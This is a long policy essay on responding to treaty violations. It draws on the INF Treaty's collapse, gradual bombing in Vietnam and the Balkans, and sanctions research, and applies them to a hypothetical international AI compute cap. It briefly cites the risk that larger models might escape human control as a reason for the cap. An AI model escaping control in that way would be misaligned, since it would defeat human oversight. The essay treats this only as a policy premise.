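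Russia made its first concrete offer at a meeting in Geneva on 15 January 2019. According to press reports, its diplomats proposed to display the 9M729 and show that it could not reach the forbidden range, if the United States would show that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused, saying that looking at a missile would not reveal how far it could fly and that Russia had to destroy the missiles, their launchers and the supporting equipment. Russia displayed a missile canister in Moscow anyway, but officials from the United States and other NATO countries did not attend.

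The United States suspended its obligations on 2 February and gave the six months' notice the treaty required for withdrawal. Putin suspended Russia's obligations the same day, calling it a "tit-for-tat response" (RFE/RL's *In Tit-For-Tat Move, Putin Announces Russian Suspension Of INF Treaty*). He ordered work on a land-based version of the Kalibr naval missile and on new, faster missiles, and told ministers not to propose any more disarmament talks. But according to OSW's *Russia’s game of shadows around the INF* (2019), he told the defence ministry not to raise its spending. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

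### From a moratorium to new missiles

After the American withdrawal, Putin promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO rejected the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In October 2020, Putin also proposed inspections in which NATO could check that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and Russia could check the launchers in Romania and Poland (Liang, 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). In January 2022, Washington said it was willing to discuss limits on these missiles and ways to verify them. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the United States broke off the talks.

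The American army developed Typhon, a land-based system that can fire Tomahawks, and took it to the Philippines for exercises in 2024. Typhon uses a variant of the Mk-41, which shows that Russia was right to think the Mk-41 could be adapted for use on land, though it doesn't prove that the launchers in Romania could have fired Tomahawks. The United States and Germany agreed in 2024 to station Typhon in Germany, but by July 2025 Washington was reconsidering.

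Russia first used Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, against Ukraine in November 2024. Russia ended its moratorium on 4 August 2025, citing American deployments. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said such methods were needed to "cool down overheated heads" in NATO capitals, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *The Russian Foreign Ministry explains why Russia lifted the moratorium*.

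Later that month, Ukrainian officials say, Russia began firing the 9M729 at Ukraine. They counted 23 launches by the end of October, including one of more than 1,200 kilometres. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) examined photographs of wreckage marked "9M729" from a village more than 600 kilometres from Russia. Jeffrey Lewis, an American missile expert, found that the parts matched what he expected of the missile. Russia had claimed in 2018 that the missile had flown less than 480 kilometres when tested at its maximum range. The simpler explanation is that the American accusation was correct, though Russia could have improved the missile since then.

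President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus said in August 2025 that his country would receive Oreshnik missiles in 2026. The chronology in Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died* ends with the missile in Belarus. In October 2026 Lithuania made a preliminary decision to lift its constitutional ban on hosting nuclear weapons, and the Kremlin warned of a new round of escalation (Reuters' *Kremlin Warns Lithuania Lifting Nuclear Arms Ban Risks Escalation* (2026)). European countries are also developing long-range missiles, most due from 2027, according to YAC News' *NATO plans deep strikes on Russian bases and factories if attacked* (2026).

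### Too weak, outweighed or counterproductive

Republicans in Congress thought the response was too slow and too weak. The Senate Republican Policy Committee wrote in *Responses to Russian INF Treaty Violations* (2017) that Obama "did essentially nothing". The committee wanted to threaten not to extend New START, refuse Russian requests for better cameras on the observation flights that another treaty allowed, and develop military responses. The dates partly support this criticism. The first sanctions aimed at the missile came nine years after the first tests and a year after deployment, when Russia had already paid for the missile and trained people to use it.

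However, the United States could hardly have punished Russia in 2008 for tests that it could not yet identify as illegal. Its best opportunity was probably between 2013, when it was sure enough to complain, and 2015, when Russia finished testing. The proposal to use New START also had a serious drawback, because Russia could have responded by ending inspections of its long-range nuclear forces. The United States would then have lost limits and information that it valued while trying to save a different treaty.

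Others thought that no reasonable response could have outweighed Russia's interest in the missile. Robert Soofer, a Pentagon official, reasoned in 2017 that its military value to Russia must exceed the political damage from violating the treaty. Coats suggested that the missile was valuable because it was cheap, hard to find when carried on a truck, and able to threaten European ports, airfields and bases without using up Russia's more expensive weapons.

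Soofer's reasoning is weaker than it sounds, because the political consequences had been mild. The violation shows that Russia valued the missile enough to accept those consequences, but not whether it would have accepted much harsher ones. Kühn and Péczeli doubted that Russia needed the missile, since its bombers, ships and long-range missiles could already reach any target in Europe. They thought the missile made more sense as insurance against China or against cruise missiles in the Romanian launchers, and noted the influence of Russia's arms industry. James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, also expected the violation to bring no "significant military advantage". If they were right, a moderate penalty might have been enough, although a weapon with little military value can still have powerful supporters in the government that builds it.

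The remaining criticism is that withdrawal gave Russia what it wanted. Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, had warned Congress that Moscow might see withdrawal as a reward, and argued that Russia alone should bear the political consequences of ending the treaty. The Republican committee agreed that Russia would probably like the United States to leave. Thielmann warned that an American violation would have divided NATO and made it easier for Moscow to excuse its own.

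Events mostly support this view for the first few years. In August 2019 Russia had missiles in the field and the United States had none, and Typhon first went abroad about five years later. NATO had also ruled out new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe, so Moscow knew it would not face the worst threat of the 1980s again. Since 2024 the balance has been less favourable to Russia. It complains about American missiles in Asia and Europe that the treaty would have banned, and its European neighbours are building more such missiles.

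### Acton's combination

James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made the best case that a different graduated strategy might have worked. In May 2017, seven months before the package, he argued that the debate about which weapons to deploy was too narrow. He said Washington had to convince Moscow that keeping the missile would hurt Russia more than it helped, that the harm would end if Russia complied, and that Russia could comply without humiliation.

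Acton first proposed measures to make the violation less worthwhile for Russia. Existing Patriot interceptors could reduce the missile's military value by protecting the transport hubs and stores that NATO would need in a war, although defending all of Europe against cruise missiles was nearly impossible. Deploying bombers and air-launched cruise missiles in Europe would create a new problem for Russia without breaking the treaty. The United States and its allies could also discourage other countries from buying a short-range version of the missile that Russia had apparently developed for export. In the terms of the earlier sections, the Patriots were an offsetting response and the other measures were punitive.

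So that the penalties could be lifted, NATO would state publicly which deployments were a response to the missile and promise to reverse only those. Leaders of the host countries would repeat the promise to Putin in person. Acton advised against developing a banned missile because doing so would make these promises harder to believe.

The last part of his proposal drew on Russia's own accusation that the Mk-41 launchers could fire cruise missiles. Russian inspectors would check that they could not, and American inspectors would check that Russia had modified the 9M729 to keep it within the legal range. Each government could tell its public that it had made the other prove its innocence.

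The United States tried versions of the first two parts, but never together. In 2015 it took substantial military measures but did not make them conditional on Russian compliance. Its 2017 package was conditional but modest, and it included research on a banned missile. Russia proposed the face-saving exchange in January 2019, after Washington had announced that it was leaving the treaty.

Acton wanted Russia to change the missile, but Moscow offered only to show that it had been legal all along. Even a modified 9M729 would have caused a legal problem, because the ban covered every missile of a forbidden type. The two governments would have had to agree to treat the shorter-range version as a new type. Negotiators could probably have written such a rule if both sides wanted the treaty to survive.

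It is doubtful that Russia wanted such a deal. Acton himself called the INF Treaty "most likely, a dead pact walking" and thought Russia would turn down the inspections at first. Russia had refused an American offer of inspections at a planned radar in the Czech Republic in 2007. Putin's 2020 proposal shows that he could accept an exchange of inspections, but he offered only to keep the 9M729 out of Kaliningrad, not to give it up elsewhere. Russia would also have had good reason to doubt that NATO would withdraw its new Patriots and bombers while Russian troops were still in Crimea.

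### When the violator would rather have no treaty

Coats believed that Russia wanted to keep the United States bound by the treaty while secretly building the missile itself. Rademaker believed that Russia wanted the treaty to end. Both could be right if Russia most wanted to be the only side cheating, but preferred having no treaty to having one that both sides observed. That order fits Russia's conduct, since it could have withdrawn legally at any time with six months' notice but instead stayed and cheated.

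Under these assumptions, American withdrawal is a real penalty because it lowers Russia's payoff by 40 points, but threatening it can't make Russia comply. If Russia believes the threat, it will keep the missile, because losing the treaty leaves it with 60 points and giving up the missile leaves it with only 40. A threat to end an agreement can restore compliance only if the violator prefers complying with the agreement to having none.

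To change Russia's choice, the United States would have needed to make a world without the treaty at least 20 points worse for Russia, and to promise to undo the damage if Russia complied. NATO did something similar in 1979, when it decided to put 572 American missiles in Europe and offered to negotiate about them. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the first missiles arrived in 1983, returned in 1985, and agreed in 1987 to destroy all such missiles on both sides. Gorbachev had other reasons for wanting a deal, so it is hard to say how much the missiles contributed. But they were a visible threat that Moscow could remove by agreeing to a deal, whereas the American missile it faced in 2018 was still a research programme.

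Russia's persistent denials made a settlement even harder, because it could hardly agree to destroy a missile for breaking a rule after saying for years that it had complied. The demand for destruction was reasonable if the American account was right, but it was also the demand Moscow would find hardest to accept. Publishing the missile's name achieved more than the earlier years of complaints, because Russia then had to replace a flat denial with a claim about range that others could check. If the United States had published the name in 2014, it might have persuaded its allies sooner, though it might also have lost an intelligence source.

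State A would face the same difficulty if State B secretly exceeded the compute cap because it expected to win an open race. B would then accept the end of the cap, and might even welcome it because it could blame A. Before threatening to abandon the cap, A should ask whether B would rather leave the agreement openly than comply with it. If so, A needs a penalty that would still hurt B after the cap was gone.

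## Whether pressure applied in steps fails: Vietnam and later cases

Many military officers would have expected the graduated American response to the 9M729 to fail. The United States bombed North Vietnam with gradually increasing force from 1965 to 1968, and its failure there gave gradualism, or pressure applied in steps, a bad name. The critics make four separate claims:

- Small first steps suggest that the state applying the pressure lacks resolve.
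- The time between steps lets the target adapt.
- A target that gets through the early steps becomes more determined.
- Each step commits the state applying the pressure to the next, until it is in a conflict that it never decided to enter.

Small first steps suit weak evidence. But if the critics are right, these steps also make a guilty B harder to bring back into compliance, which would make them much less useful to A.

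### Pressure as a way of bargaining

The theory came largely from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *Arms and Influence* (1966) distinguished coercion from brute force. An army uses brute force when it takes a hill, and coercion when it hurts the enemy, or threatens to, until the enemy leaves. Schelling thought the power to hurt worked best "when held in reserve", since a state that has destroyed everything its enemy values has nothing left to threaten.

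*Airpower and Gradual Escalation* (Huggins 2000), a thesis by an American Air Force major, lists five conditions for coercion that follow from Schelling's work. Both sides must prefer some settlement to continued conflict, the threat must be strong enough, and the target must believe it. The target must also believe that giving in will not bring new demands, and it must have time to give in, which a sudden, overwhelming attack does not allow.

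Officials in Washington had reached similar conclusions from experience. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, concluded from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that slowly rising pressure could control a crisis and send messages to an opponent. In November 1964 William Bundy of the State Department and John McNaughton of the Defense Department drafted a paper on options in Vietnam that the State Department later published. One approach under discussion was a "slow squeeze" on the North. According to *Part IV C 2c* of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, the president's advisers seem to have believed that carefully calculated doses of force could produce predictable responses from Hanoi.

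McNaughton himself was less confident. In January 1965 he sent McNamara a pessimistic memorandum about South Vietnam, and McNamara's pencilled notes show more faith in air strikes than McNaughton had. In a memorandum of 24 March, McNaughton tried to assess the risk at each point where the war might escalate. He concluded that the situation probably could not improve without extreme measures against the North, American ground troops, or both. The Pentagon Papers' *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins* describes similar doubts among most civilian officials who favoured gradual bombing. They expected less from it than the generals expected from heavy bombing, and one assessment gave it only "some faint hope" of improving matters.

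### How Rolling Thunder worked

*Rolling Thunder* (Parks, 1982) says the bombing campaign, Operation Rolling Thunder, was meant to slow the flow of men and supplies into South Vietnam and increase the resources it required, raise South Vietnamese morale, and punish the North's leaders for continuing the war. The United States made clear that it would not invade the North, so Hanoi knew from the start that it would not face the worst threat.

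The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had proposed a quick attack on 94 targets to destroy the North's industry and its capacity to make war. Johnson rejected this. Clodfelter (2015) writes in *The Limits of Airpower or the Limits of Strategy* that Johnson did so because he feared that China or the Soviet Union would intervene, did not want the war to displace his anti-poverty programme, and worried that America would look like a bully.

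Bombing was supposed to move gradually north towards Hanoi and Haiphong, where most of the industry was, so that North Vietnam's leaders would see the danger approaching and give in before they lost that industry. At a conference in Honolulu in April 1965, officials agreed that it was important not to "kill the hostage" by destroying those assets too soon. Johnson and McNamara refused to approve several weeks of attacks in advance. Johnson chose many of the targets with his civilian advisers after lunch on Tuesdays, and no military officer attended these meetings regularly until October 1967.

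An attempted coup in Saigon, a diplomatic initiative and bad weather delayed the campaign's first raid from 20 February to 2 March, when 104 American aircraft attacked an ammunition depot and 19 South Vietnamese aircraft attacked a naval base. The next raid came twelve days later. In between, Maxwell Taylor, the American ambassador in Saigon, complained that the long delay and the light attacks were weakening the signal to Hanoi. Huggins, drawing on the political scientist Wallace Thies, found that the early raids hit targets near Hanoi one week and near the border with the South the next, rather than moving steadily north.

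Johnson ordered a first pause in the bombing on 13 May. North Vietnam's ambassador in Moscow refused to receive the American message explaining it, and a written copy came back apparently unopened. In the message, the United States insisted that peace depended on the North ending its attacks in the South, which Hanoi regarded as a demand for surrender. The United States resumed bombing on 18 May. A few hours later, a North Vietnamese official in Paris seemed to soften Hanoi's terms, but later contacts did not establish whether he had meant to.

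Library of War's *Operation Rolling Thunder* counts about 304,000 American sorties, or individual flights, by the time Johnson ended the campaign in October 1968. That campaign and the shorter ones of 1972 dropped about a million tons of bombs on North Vietnam. American aircraft destroyed most of the country's oil storage in 1966, then attacked its power plants and its only steel mill and cement factory in 1967. After these attacks, the United States could no longer use the threat of destroying this industry as leverage, and Hanoi was still fighting.

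### What the critics got right

The claim about adaptation has the best support. In August 1964 North Vietnam had 1,400 anti-aircraft guns and 22 radars for detecting aircraft. By early 1967 it had 7,000 to 10,000 guns and more than 200 sites for Soviet surface-to-air missiles. To avoid the missiles, American pilots flew lower, where the guns could reach them. Guns caused more than 80 per cent of American aircraft losses in the war. The North also camouflaged its roads and trails, spread its fuel around the country in drums and small tanks, and used the pauses to repair its defences and send more men south.

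Washington could have prevented some of this. In April 1965 the Joint Chiefs asked to destroy a missile site near Hanoi before it was ready, but did not get permission. General William Westmoreland, the American commander in South Vietnam, recalled McNaughton dismissing the missiles as "just a political ploy by the Russians to appease Hanoi". Washington held back to signal that North Vietnam should not use the missiles, but North Vietnam used them anyway.

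It is harder to show that gentle early raids encouraged Hanoi. In June 1964 a Canadian diplomat passed on an American warning of the "greatest devastation" if the war escalated, and the raids of March 1965 were much milder than that. Studies of bombing in the Second World War found that people took heart when an attack was lighter than they had feared, so Huggins thinks the North Vietnamese probably did too. But Huggins has no record of what North Vietnam's leaders thought of the first raids.

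The Pentagon Papers conclude that the bombing "seemed to stiffen rather than soften Hanoi's backbone". Heavier bombing might have done the same. When Israel began striking deep inside Egypt in 1970, Egyptians rallied around President Nasser, who then obtained Soviet forces to help defend the country.

The bombing drew the United States further into the war. Two battalions of marines landed on 8 March 1965 to guard the air base at Da Nang, and in early April Johnson allowed American troops to fight offensively. That summer he began increasing the number of troops from 75,000 to about 200,000. The main cause of this growing involvement was the weakness of the South Vietnamese government, which bombing the North could not fix, whether done quickly or slowly. However, moving in steps made it easier to avoid a clear decision about the whole war. The administration deliberately turned single reprisals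 into a sustained campaign "as gradually and imperceptibly as possible", so the public had less chance than the president to choose that course.

Taylor, who in 1965 had wanted raids that moved relentlessly north, later made a related criticism. He wrote in his 1972 memoir that gradualism had prolonged the war and given the anti-war movement time to grow. A state that applies pressure slowly has to keep its own public's support for longer.

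### Whether hitting harder would have worked

Admiral U.S. Grant Sharp, who directed Rolling Thunder, thought the politicians had wasted air power that could have won the war. "Our airpower did not fail us; it was the decision makers," he wrote in 1977. *Gradualism on Trial*, an Air Force history, similarly describes the restrictions on the bombing as self-defeating.

*The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) finds that the U.S. government's SIGMA war games, played between 1962 and 1967, repeatedly predicted a long, costly war that bombing could not win. Officials and officers played the two sides. The Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report* covers a four-day game in April 1964 with three teams of about 15 players. Kempster (1985) reported in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* that General Earle Wheeler led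 the team playing North Vietnam in another game late that summer.

George Ball, a senior State Department official, cited one of the games in 1964 to argue against bombing the North. General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force complained that the games gave too little weight to airpower. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results reached Johnson.

The games are not strong evidence about heavy bombing, because American players were guessing how Hanoi would react. One director's often-quoted comment that the North could absorb any amount of punishment referred only to the raids South Vietnam could then carry out. CIA head John McCone lost confidence in bombing after taking part in the games, but in April 1965 he still argued that sending troops into combat made sense only if the air strikes became much heavier.

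Clodfelter has a better reason to doubt Sharp. He argues that the communist forces in the South needed so little from outside that no amount of American bombing could have stopped it getting through. In August 1967 these forces numbered about 300,000, most of them local guerrillas, and they fought on average about one day a month. They needed only 34 tons of supplies a day from outside South Vietnam, which 14 trucks carrying two and a half tons each could deliver. The North imported more than a hundred times as much.

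*Bombing to Win* (Pape, 1996) studied more than 30 air campaigns and concluded that bombing coerces an enemy by defeating its military strategy, not by hurting its economy, people or leaders. On this view, Rolling Thunder had too little to attack because the enemy was fighting a guerrilla war. According to a critique in War on the Rocks, historians have since reinterpreted several of Pape's cases and later wars have added evidence, but the point about guerrillas does not depend on those cases.

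Huggins represents the target's choice with a simple inequality. The target gives in if

cost of resisting − benefit of resisting > cost of complying − benefit of complying

Suppose uniting Vietnam was worth 100 points to Hanoi's leaders, they would have lost another 50 in power and reputation by abandoning it, and the development aid that Johnson offered in April 1965 was worth 10. To make them give up, the bombing then had to do more than 140 points of damage. If everything the Americans were willing to destroy was worth only 90, Hanoi would have held out whether the bombing took three weeks or three years.

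These numbers are invented, but Hanoi's leaders did put an extremely high value on unification. A faster attack might have done more total damage, because the defences were weak in 1965, or changed what Hanoi expected to happen next. It would also have made war with China more likely.

### Why bombing worked better in 1972

President Nixon's bombing in 1972 is the critics' best counterexample. In March more than 100,000 North Vietnamese troops invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery. They needed large amounts of fuel and ammunition, which made their supply lines worth bombing. In May American aircraft began attacking those lines in Operation Linebacker, and the navy mined Haiphong harbour. China and the Soviet Union, which wanted better relations with Washington, did little to protect their ally.

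Nixon also asked for less than Johnson, who had wanted a stable, non-communist South Vietnam. Nixon wanted American prisoners back and a reasonable interval before the South might fall, and he was willing to let North Vietnamese troops stay where they were when the fighting stopped. By October the United States and North Vietnam had almost agreed on a settlement, but South Vietnam's president rejected it and the talks broke down.

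In December Nixon ordered Linebacker II, a much more intense campaign. Over 11 days, the United States dropped about 20,000 tons of bombs on the North and lost 15 of its largest bombers. North Vietnam counted 1,623 civilian deaths. Hanoi agreed to return to the talks, and the settlement of January 1973 differed little from the October draft. Nixon later claimed that the same attack would have ended the war in 1969, which seems doubtful because it would have come before the invasion, Hanoi's smaller demands and its isolation. The December bombing brought North Vietnam back to terms it had already been ready to accept, but did not make it give up the South, which it conquered in 1975.

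### Signals that got lost inside both governments

In *When Governments Collide*, Thies criticises gradualism without assuming that heavier bombing would have succeeded. American officials assumed that gradual escalation would force Hanoi to comply, that they could coordinate words and deeds to send clear signals, and that they could turn military force on and off at will. Thies found all three assumptions much less reliable than the officials had expected, partly because neither government behaved like a single rational person.

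Even when officials in Washington agreed on a message, the air raids often failed to convey it. Two reprisal raids in February 1965 used 267 sorties against 491 buildings, destroying 47 and damaging 22. McNamara said the raids had communicated resolve but would "carry a hollow ring" if later ones did no more damage. The Air Force and Navy also competed to fly the most sorties. When bombs ran short in 1966, they sent aircraft out with partial loads, and one pilot attacked a large bridge with only a cannon. Hanoi would have needed very good intelligence to distinguish raids intended as messages from those that resulted from weather, supply problems or rivalry between the services.

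American officials were equally bad at reading North Vietnam. Taylor admitted that in 1965 they knew "virtually nothing" about its leaders' intentions. They treated an attack by North Vietnamese patrol boats in August 1964 as Hanoi's decision, although a local commander had ordered it. They also overlooked the position of Le Duan, whose faction had spent years persuading the ruling party to fight for the South. The faction's members could have lost their careers, and perhaps their lives, if they had given way under bombing. By 1967 McNamara had lost faith in the campaign and was leading the attempt to scale it back, according to *Part IV C 7 b* of the Pentagon Papers.

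### Bosnia and Kosovo

Huggins thinks NATO's campaigns in the Balkans show that gradualism can succeed. From 1992 NATO aircraft monitored Bosnian airspace, then enforced a ban on flights, and later carried out small strikes on Bosnian Serb forces. The strikes did little good. Both NATO and the United Nations had to approve each one, and several governments feared that the Serbs would take revenge on their peacekeepers. In August and September 1995 NATO bombed heavily, and the Bosnian Serbs soon gave in.

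This case seems to support the critics more. The small steps failed for three years, and the heavy attack worked within weeks, with help from Croatian and Bosnian ground offensives and from Serbia's president, Slobodan Milosevic, who had turned against his former allies. But the small strikes exposed a real lack of resolve in NATO, whose members had not agreed on what to do if the strikes failed. The American officials who began Rolling Thunder had likewise not agreed on how far their graduated campaign should go.

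NATO solved this problem in the summer of 1995 by giving its commander, General Michael Ryan, advance authority to attack two of three prepared groups of targets once a Serb action triggered the campaign. Ryan could then increase the pressure without asking 16 governments again. He chose the aiming points himself, because one bomb in the wrong place might have split the alliance.

Kosovo is a closer test. In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its repression of Kosovo's Albanian majority, and many officials expected Milosevic to yield within days. When he did not, NATO added aircraft and began bombing bridges, power stations and government buildings. After 78 days he withdrew his forces. Gradual bombing had worked, but Russia had also joined in pressing him to settle, NATO was openly considering an invasion, and the terms were easier than those he had rejected in March. The new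 terms, for example, no longer gave NATO troops access to all of Yugoslavia. Historians still disagree about which of these mattered most.

NATO started slowly, and while it was increasing its attacks, Yugoslav forces drove more than 800,000 Albanians out of Kosovo. Most returned that summer, but thousands had died. Even if pressure applied in steps eventually works, the target can in the meantime do what the pressure was meant to prevent.

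### Sanctions all at once or in stages

Many more countries have faced economic sanctions than bombing campaigns, so researchers can compare sanctions cases statistically. The best-known study is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues. Its 2007 edition covers 174 cases and counts about a third as at least partly successful. It advises governments to impose sanctions at full strength from the start, before the target can find other suppliers and customers.

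The advice is sensible, but the statistics behind it are hard to interpret. Successful sanctions tend to be short, which may be because quick, heavy sanctions work better, or may just be because governments lift sanctions once the target gives in. Governments are also more likely to impose sanctions in stages when their allies are reluctant or the target is an important trading partner, and such cases would be difficult at any pace.

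Studies of imposed sanctions also miss the cases in which a threat was enough. Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Valentin Krustev published a data set in 2009 that included sanctions threatened between 1971 and 2000, and found that targets often gave way before any sanctions began. The states that suffer sanctions are therefore unusually stubborn. A government that skipped the warning and imposed everything at once would bear the economic cost of sanctions it might not have needed.

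Serbia shows that both tightening sanctions and offering to ease them can change a target's behavior. The political scientist Alexander George noted that tighter sanctions seemed to make Serbia's leaders support a UN peace plan for Bosnia and, for a while, press the Bosnian Serbs to accept it. Later, according to Huggins, the promise of lighter sanctions persuaded Milosevic to cut his ties with the Bosnian Serbs. A state that imposes sanctions in parts can also lift them in parts as the target complies.

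### What carries over to a dispute about AI

Johnson wanted North Vietnam to give up its central aim, which it had never agreed to do. A should have an easier task, because it wants B to return to a limit that B once accepted. Nixon likewise found it easier to get North Vietnam back to the terms of October 1972. But B may no longer accept the limit, just as Russia stopped accepting the INF Treaty, especially if the limit now restricts B more than it did at first.

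Adaptation is a danger in either case. Suppose A plans four steps that would do B 10, 20, 30 and 40 points of harm, a total of 100, and B would give up its forbidden run to avoid more than 80. If A took all four steps at once, B would stop. If A spreads them out and B uses each interval to reduce the harm from all later steps by a quarter, the total falls to about 59 points and B continues the run.

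But A may be wrong about the run. After the single alarm in the earlier example, B had a 68 per cent chance of being innocent. If A responds with all four steps at once, the expected harm to an innocent B is 68 points. If A takes only the first step and then learns the truth, the expected harm is about 7. Gradualism is therefore a much better policy while A is still finding out what happened than after inspectors have found the records of a forbidden run, because small steps then lose their main advantage but still have all their faults.

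The table lists the conditions under which each fault would return.

| Weakness | When it would return | What A could do |
|---|---|---|
| A looks irresolute | A's agencies or allies have not agreed on any later step | Approve the whole sequence before starting it, and tell B what comes next |
| B adapts | B can finish the run, copy the model to other sites or stockpile chips between steps | Set deadlines shorter than B needs to do these things |
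| B becomes more determined | B's leaders have publicly denied the breach, or their power depends on the AI programme | Begin in private, and let B comply without confessing |
| A commits itself to more than it intended | The plan has no point at which A stops, and officials want to justify the steps they have taken | Decide in advance when to review the plan and when to return to the cap |
| B misreads the steps | A company acted without B's government, or A takes unrelated measures against B at the same time | State what each step answers and what would end it |

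A would have the most trouble with the deadlines. If it gave B three weeks to respond to each of four steps, the sequence would take 84 days, and the suspected run needs only 60. A could ask B to shut down the site while they talk, which would remove any reason for B to stall. But if the chips are answering users' questions, B would have to switch off a legitimate service to prove its innocence, and it might well refuse. A would do better to demand access within days and prepare its later steps while B is still considering the first.

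## Matching an AI breach in kind

Suppose B refuses to admit inspectors, or inspectors find records of a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations. A's obvious next step is to suspend some of its own commitments, as the United States did when it withheld data under New START. Under an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, A could suspend at least five things.

| What A suspends | What A can measure | Does it equal B's gain? | How soon it takes effect | Can A undo it? |
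|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cap, for one run of 2 × 10²⁶ | Operations | Only if both sides' methods are equally good | Sixty days with 100,000 chips | A can stop, but it keeps the model |
| The cap, by raising its own to 2 × 10²⁶ | The new ceiling | Probably more, since A can train many models | At once on paper, sixty days for a model | A can lower the ceiling, but it keeps the models |
| The ban on some research | Staff and projects, but not what they will discover | Nobody can predict | Perhaps weeks to start, with results at any time | No, since researchers can't unlearn a method |
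| Declarations of its own runs | Missing reports | No, since A gains no ability | At once | Yes, by supplying the reports later |
| Inspections of its own sites | Refused visits | No | At once | Partly, since the records will have a gap |

A single run most closely matches what B did. Raising the cap would give A much more, because every developer in A could train models of the new size for as long as the higher cap lasted.

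Reopening research is the hardest response to keep in proportion. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the compute needed for a given ability about sevenfold. If A's researchers made an equally large improvement, a run at A's legal limit of 10²⁶ would match a run of about 7 × 10²⁶ with the old methods, more than three times the size of B's forbidden run. Or they might find nothing. If a new method leaked, the cap would restrain everyone less.

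### Equal compute and unequal models

Even a run of exactly 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the same size as B's, may not give A an equally capable model. If A's methods are a year behind B's, then at the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, A needs 6 × 10²⁶ operations to match B's model. B would see a run three times the size of its own and could reasonably call it an escalation. If A is a year ahead, it needs only about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, which the cap already allows, so it could match B's model without suspending anything.

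The number of chips matters too. With 50,000 H100s instead of 100,000, A's matching run would take 120 days. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out that even when two countries have equally capable models, the one with more compute can use its model more widely and gain more from it.

The same response can therefore be weak from one state and overwhelming from another. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower who is six months behind and makes most of its progress by picking up the leader's ideas. At the same date and level of ability, the follower's own research moves at about 13 per cent of the leader's full speed. These figures come from an assumed scenario, but they illustrate why a follower might see a month of "matching" by the leader as a much larger breach than its own.

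A could try to match the ability of B's model directly, by testing it and training its own model to the same score. That would require access to B's model and tests that B could not cheat on, which Aarne and Petrie consider technically difficult. They also discuss rules under which states share access to leading models to preserve the balance of power. If B had to share its forbidden model, A would get much the same ability without a new training run. But this would make sense only if A feared falling behind more than it feared the model.

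### When larger models endanger both sides

If A and B accepted the cap because they thought larger models might escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon, a matching training run by A adds to the danger for A's own population as well as B's, so B may doubt that A would go through with it.

Gan's model gives a condition for when the threat to resume is believable. Let p₁ be the chance of catastrophe if only B develops AI further and p₂ the chance if both do. Y is the value to A of surviving, apart from any strategic advantage. Z is the value of controlling the technology, χ is the share of that control A would expect from a race, and K is the extra cost of development. A prefers racing to waiting if

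(1 − p₂)χZ > K + (p₂ − p₁)Y

The left side is the influence A recovers by racing, weighted by the chance of surviving to use it. The right side is the cost of the race plus the added risk to everything else A values. In Gan's main example, p₁ is 20 per cent, p₂ is 40 per cent, Y is 1, Z is 4, χ is one half and K is 0.6. The left side is then 1.2 and the right side is 0.8, so B should believe the threat. If p₂ alone rises above about 53 per cent, A would rather wait than race, and B can cheat knowing this.

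The danger of a race makes a cap worth having, but it can undermine the threat to resume racing that is supposed to enforce the cap. Gan also tries a more dangerous scenario, in which an immediate race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The threat is not credible at first, but it becomes credible after 6.1 months, because safety research during the pause has made a race more survivable. When Gan instead assumes a 28 per cent risk, the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding the race is worth less, and at the assumed cost of monitoring the two sides would stop paying for the agreement almost at once.

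Aarne and Petrie are more optimistic. In the verification-based agreement they describe, a state that found another cheating would probably stop complying too, "resulting in a world that is more dangerous for everyone involved". They think this could deter cheating, because the first violator would gain only a small lead over a rival that can respond immediately. By their calculation, even a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement, if each values winning about one and a half times as much as the existing balance and cheating first gives at most a 75 per cent chance of winning. But they assume in their model that one side's defection restarts the race. The model does not cover the possibility that the other side would rather stay out of it, which is the problem Gan's condition addresses.

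One run is also less dangerous than a full race, so A might carry out a limited threat even if it would not carry out a larger one. And governments may not see the danger as shared. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, reports that Bessent said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A government that talks like this could easily convince B that it would resume training, but might find it harder to convince B that it would ever stop.

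A matching run would also make the agreement harder to restore. Scher and colleagues warn that once someone has trained a model that could do catastrophic harm, inspectors have to monitor how people use it as well as any new training. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on their proposal, suggests checking for forbidden uses or allowing chips to run only approved models. If A matched B, inspectors would have to monitor the use of two dangerous models instead of one.

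*AI Breakout Time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, recommends the opposite of matching. It proposes limits that would keep anyone from reaching dangerous capabilities in less than two or three years, and would tighten them if that time shrank. For example, if someone released a model above the limit, the authority running the pause would reduce the amount of compute anyone could hold. This fits the shared-danger view well, but the post mainly addresses rogue actors and leaks. If B were the violator, B would have to accept the lower limit too, because A would be rewarding the breach if it tightened only its own limits.

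### Keeping B in view

If A refuses inspections of its sites, it adds no dangerous model to the world, and it could keep inspecting B's sites for a while. But B would probably close them in return, and A would then lose its best way of learning that B had gone back to the cap. A can't follow a policy of ending retaliation when B complies, such as generous tit-for-tat, without knowing when B complies.

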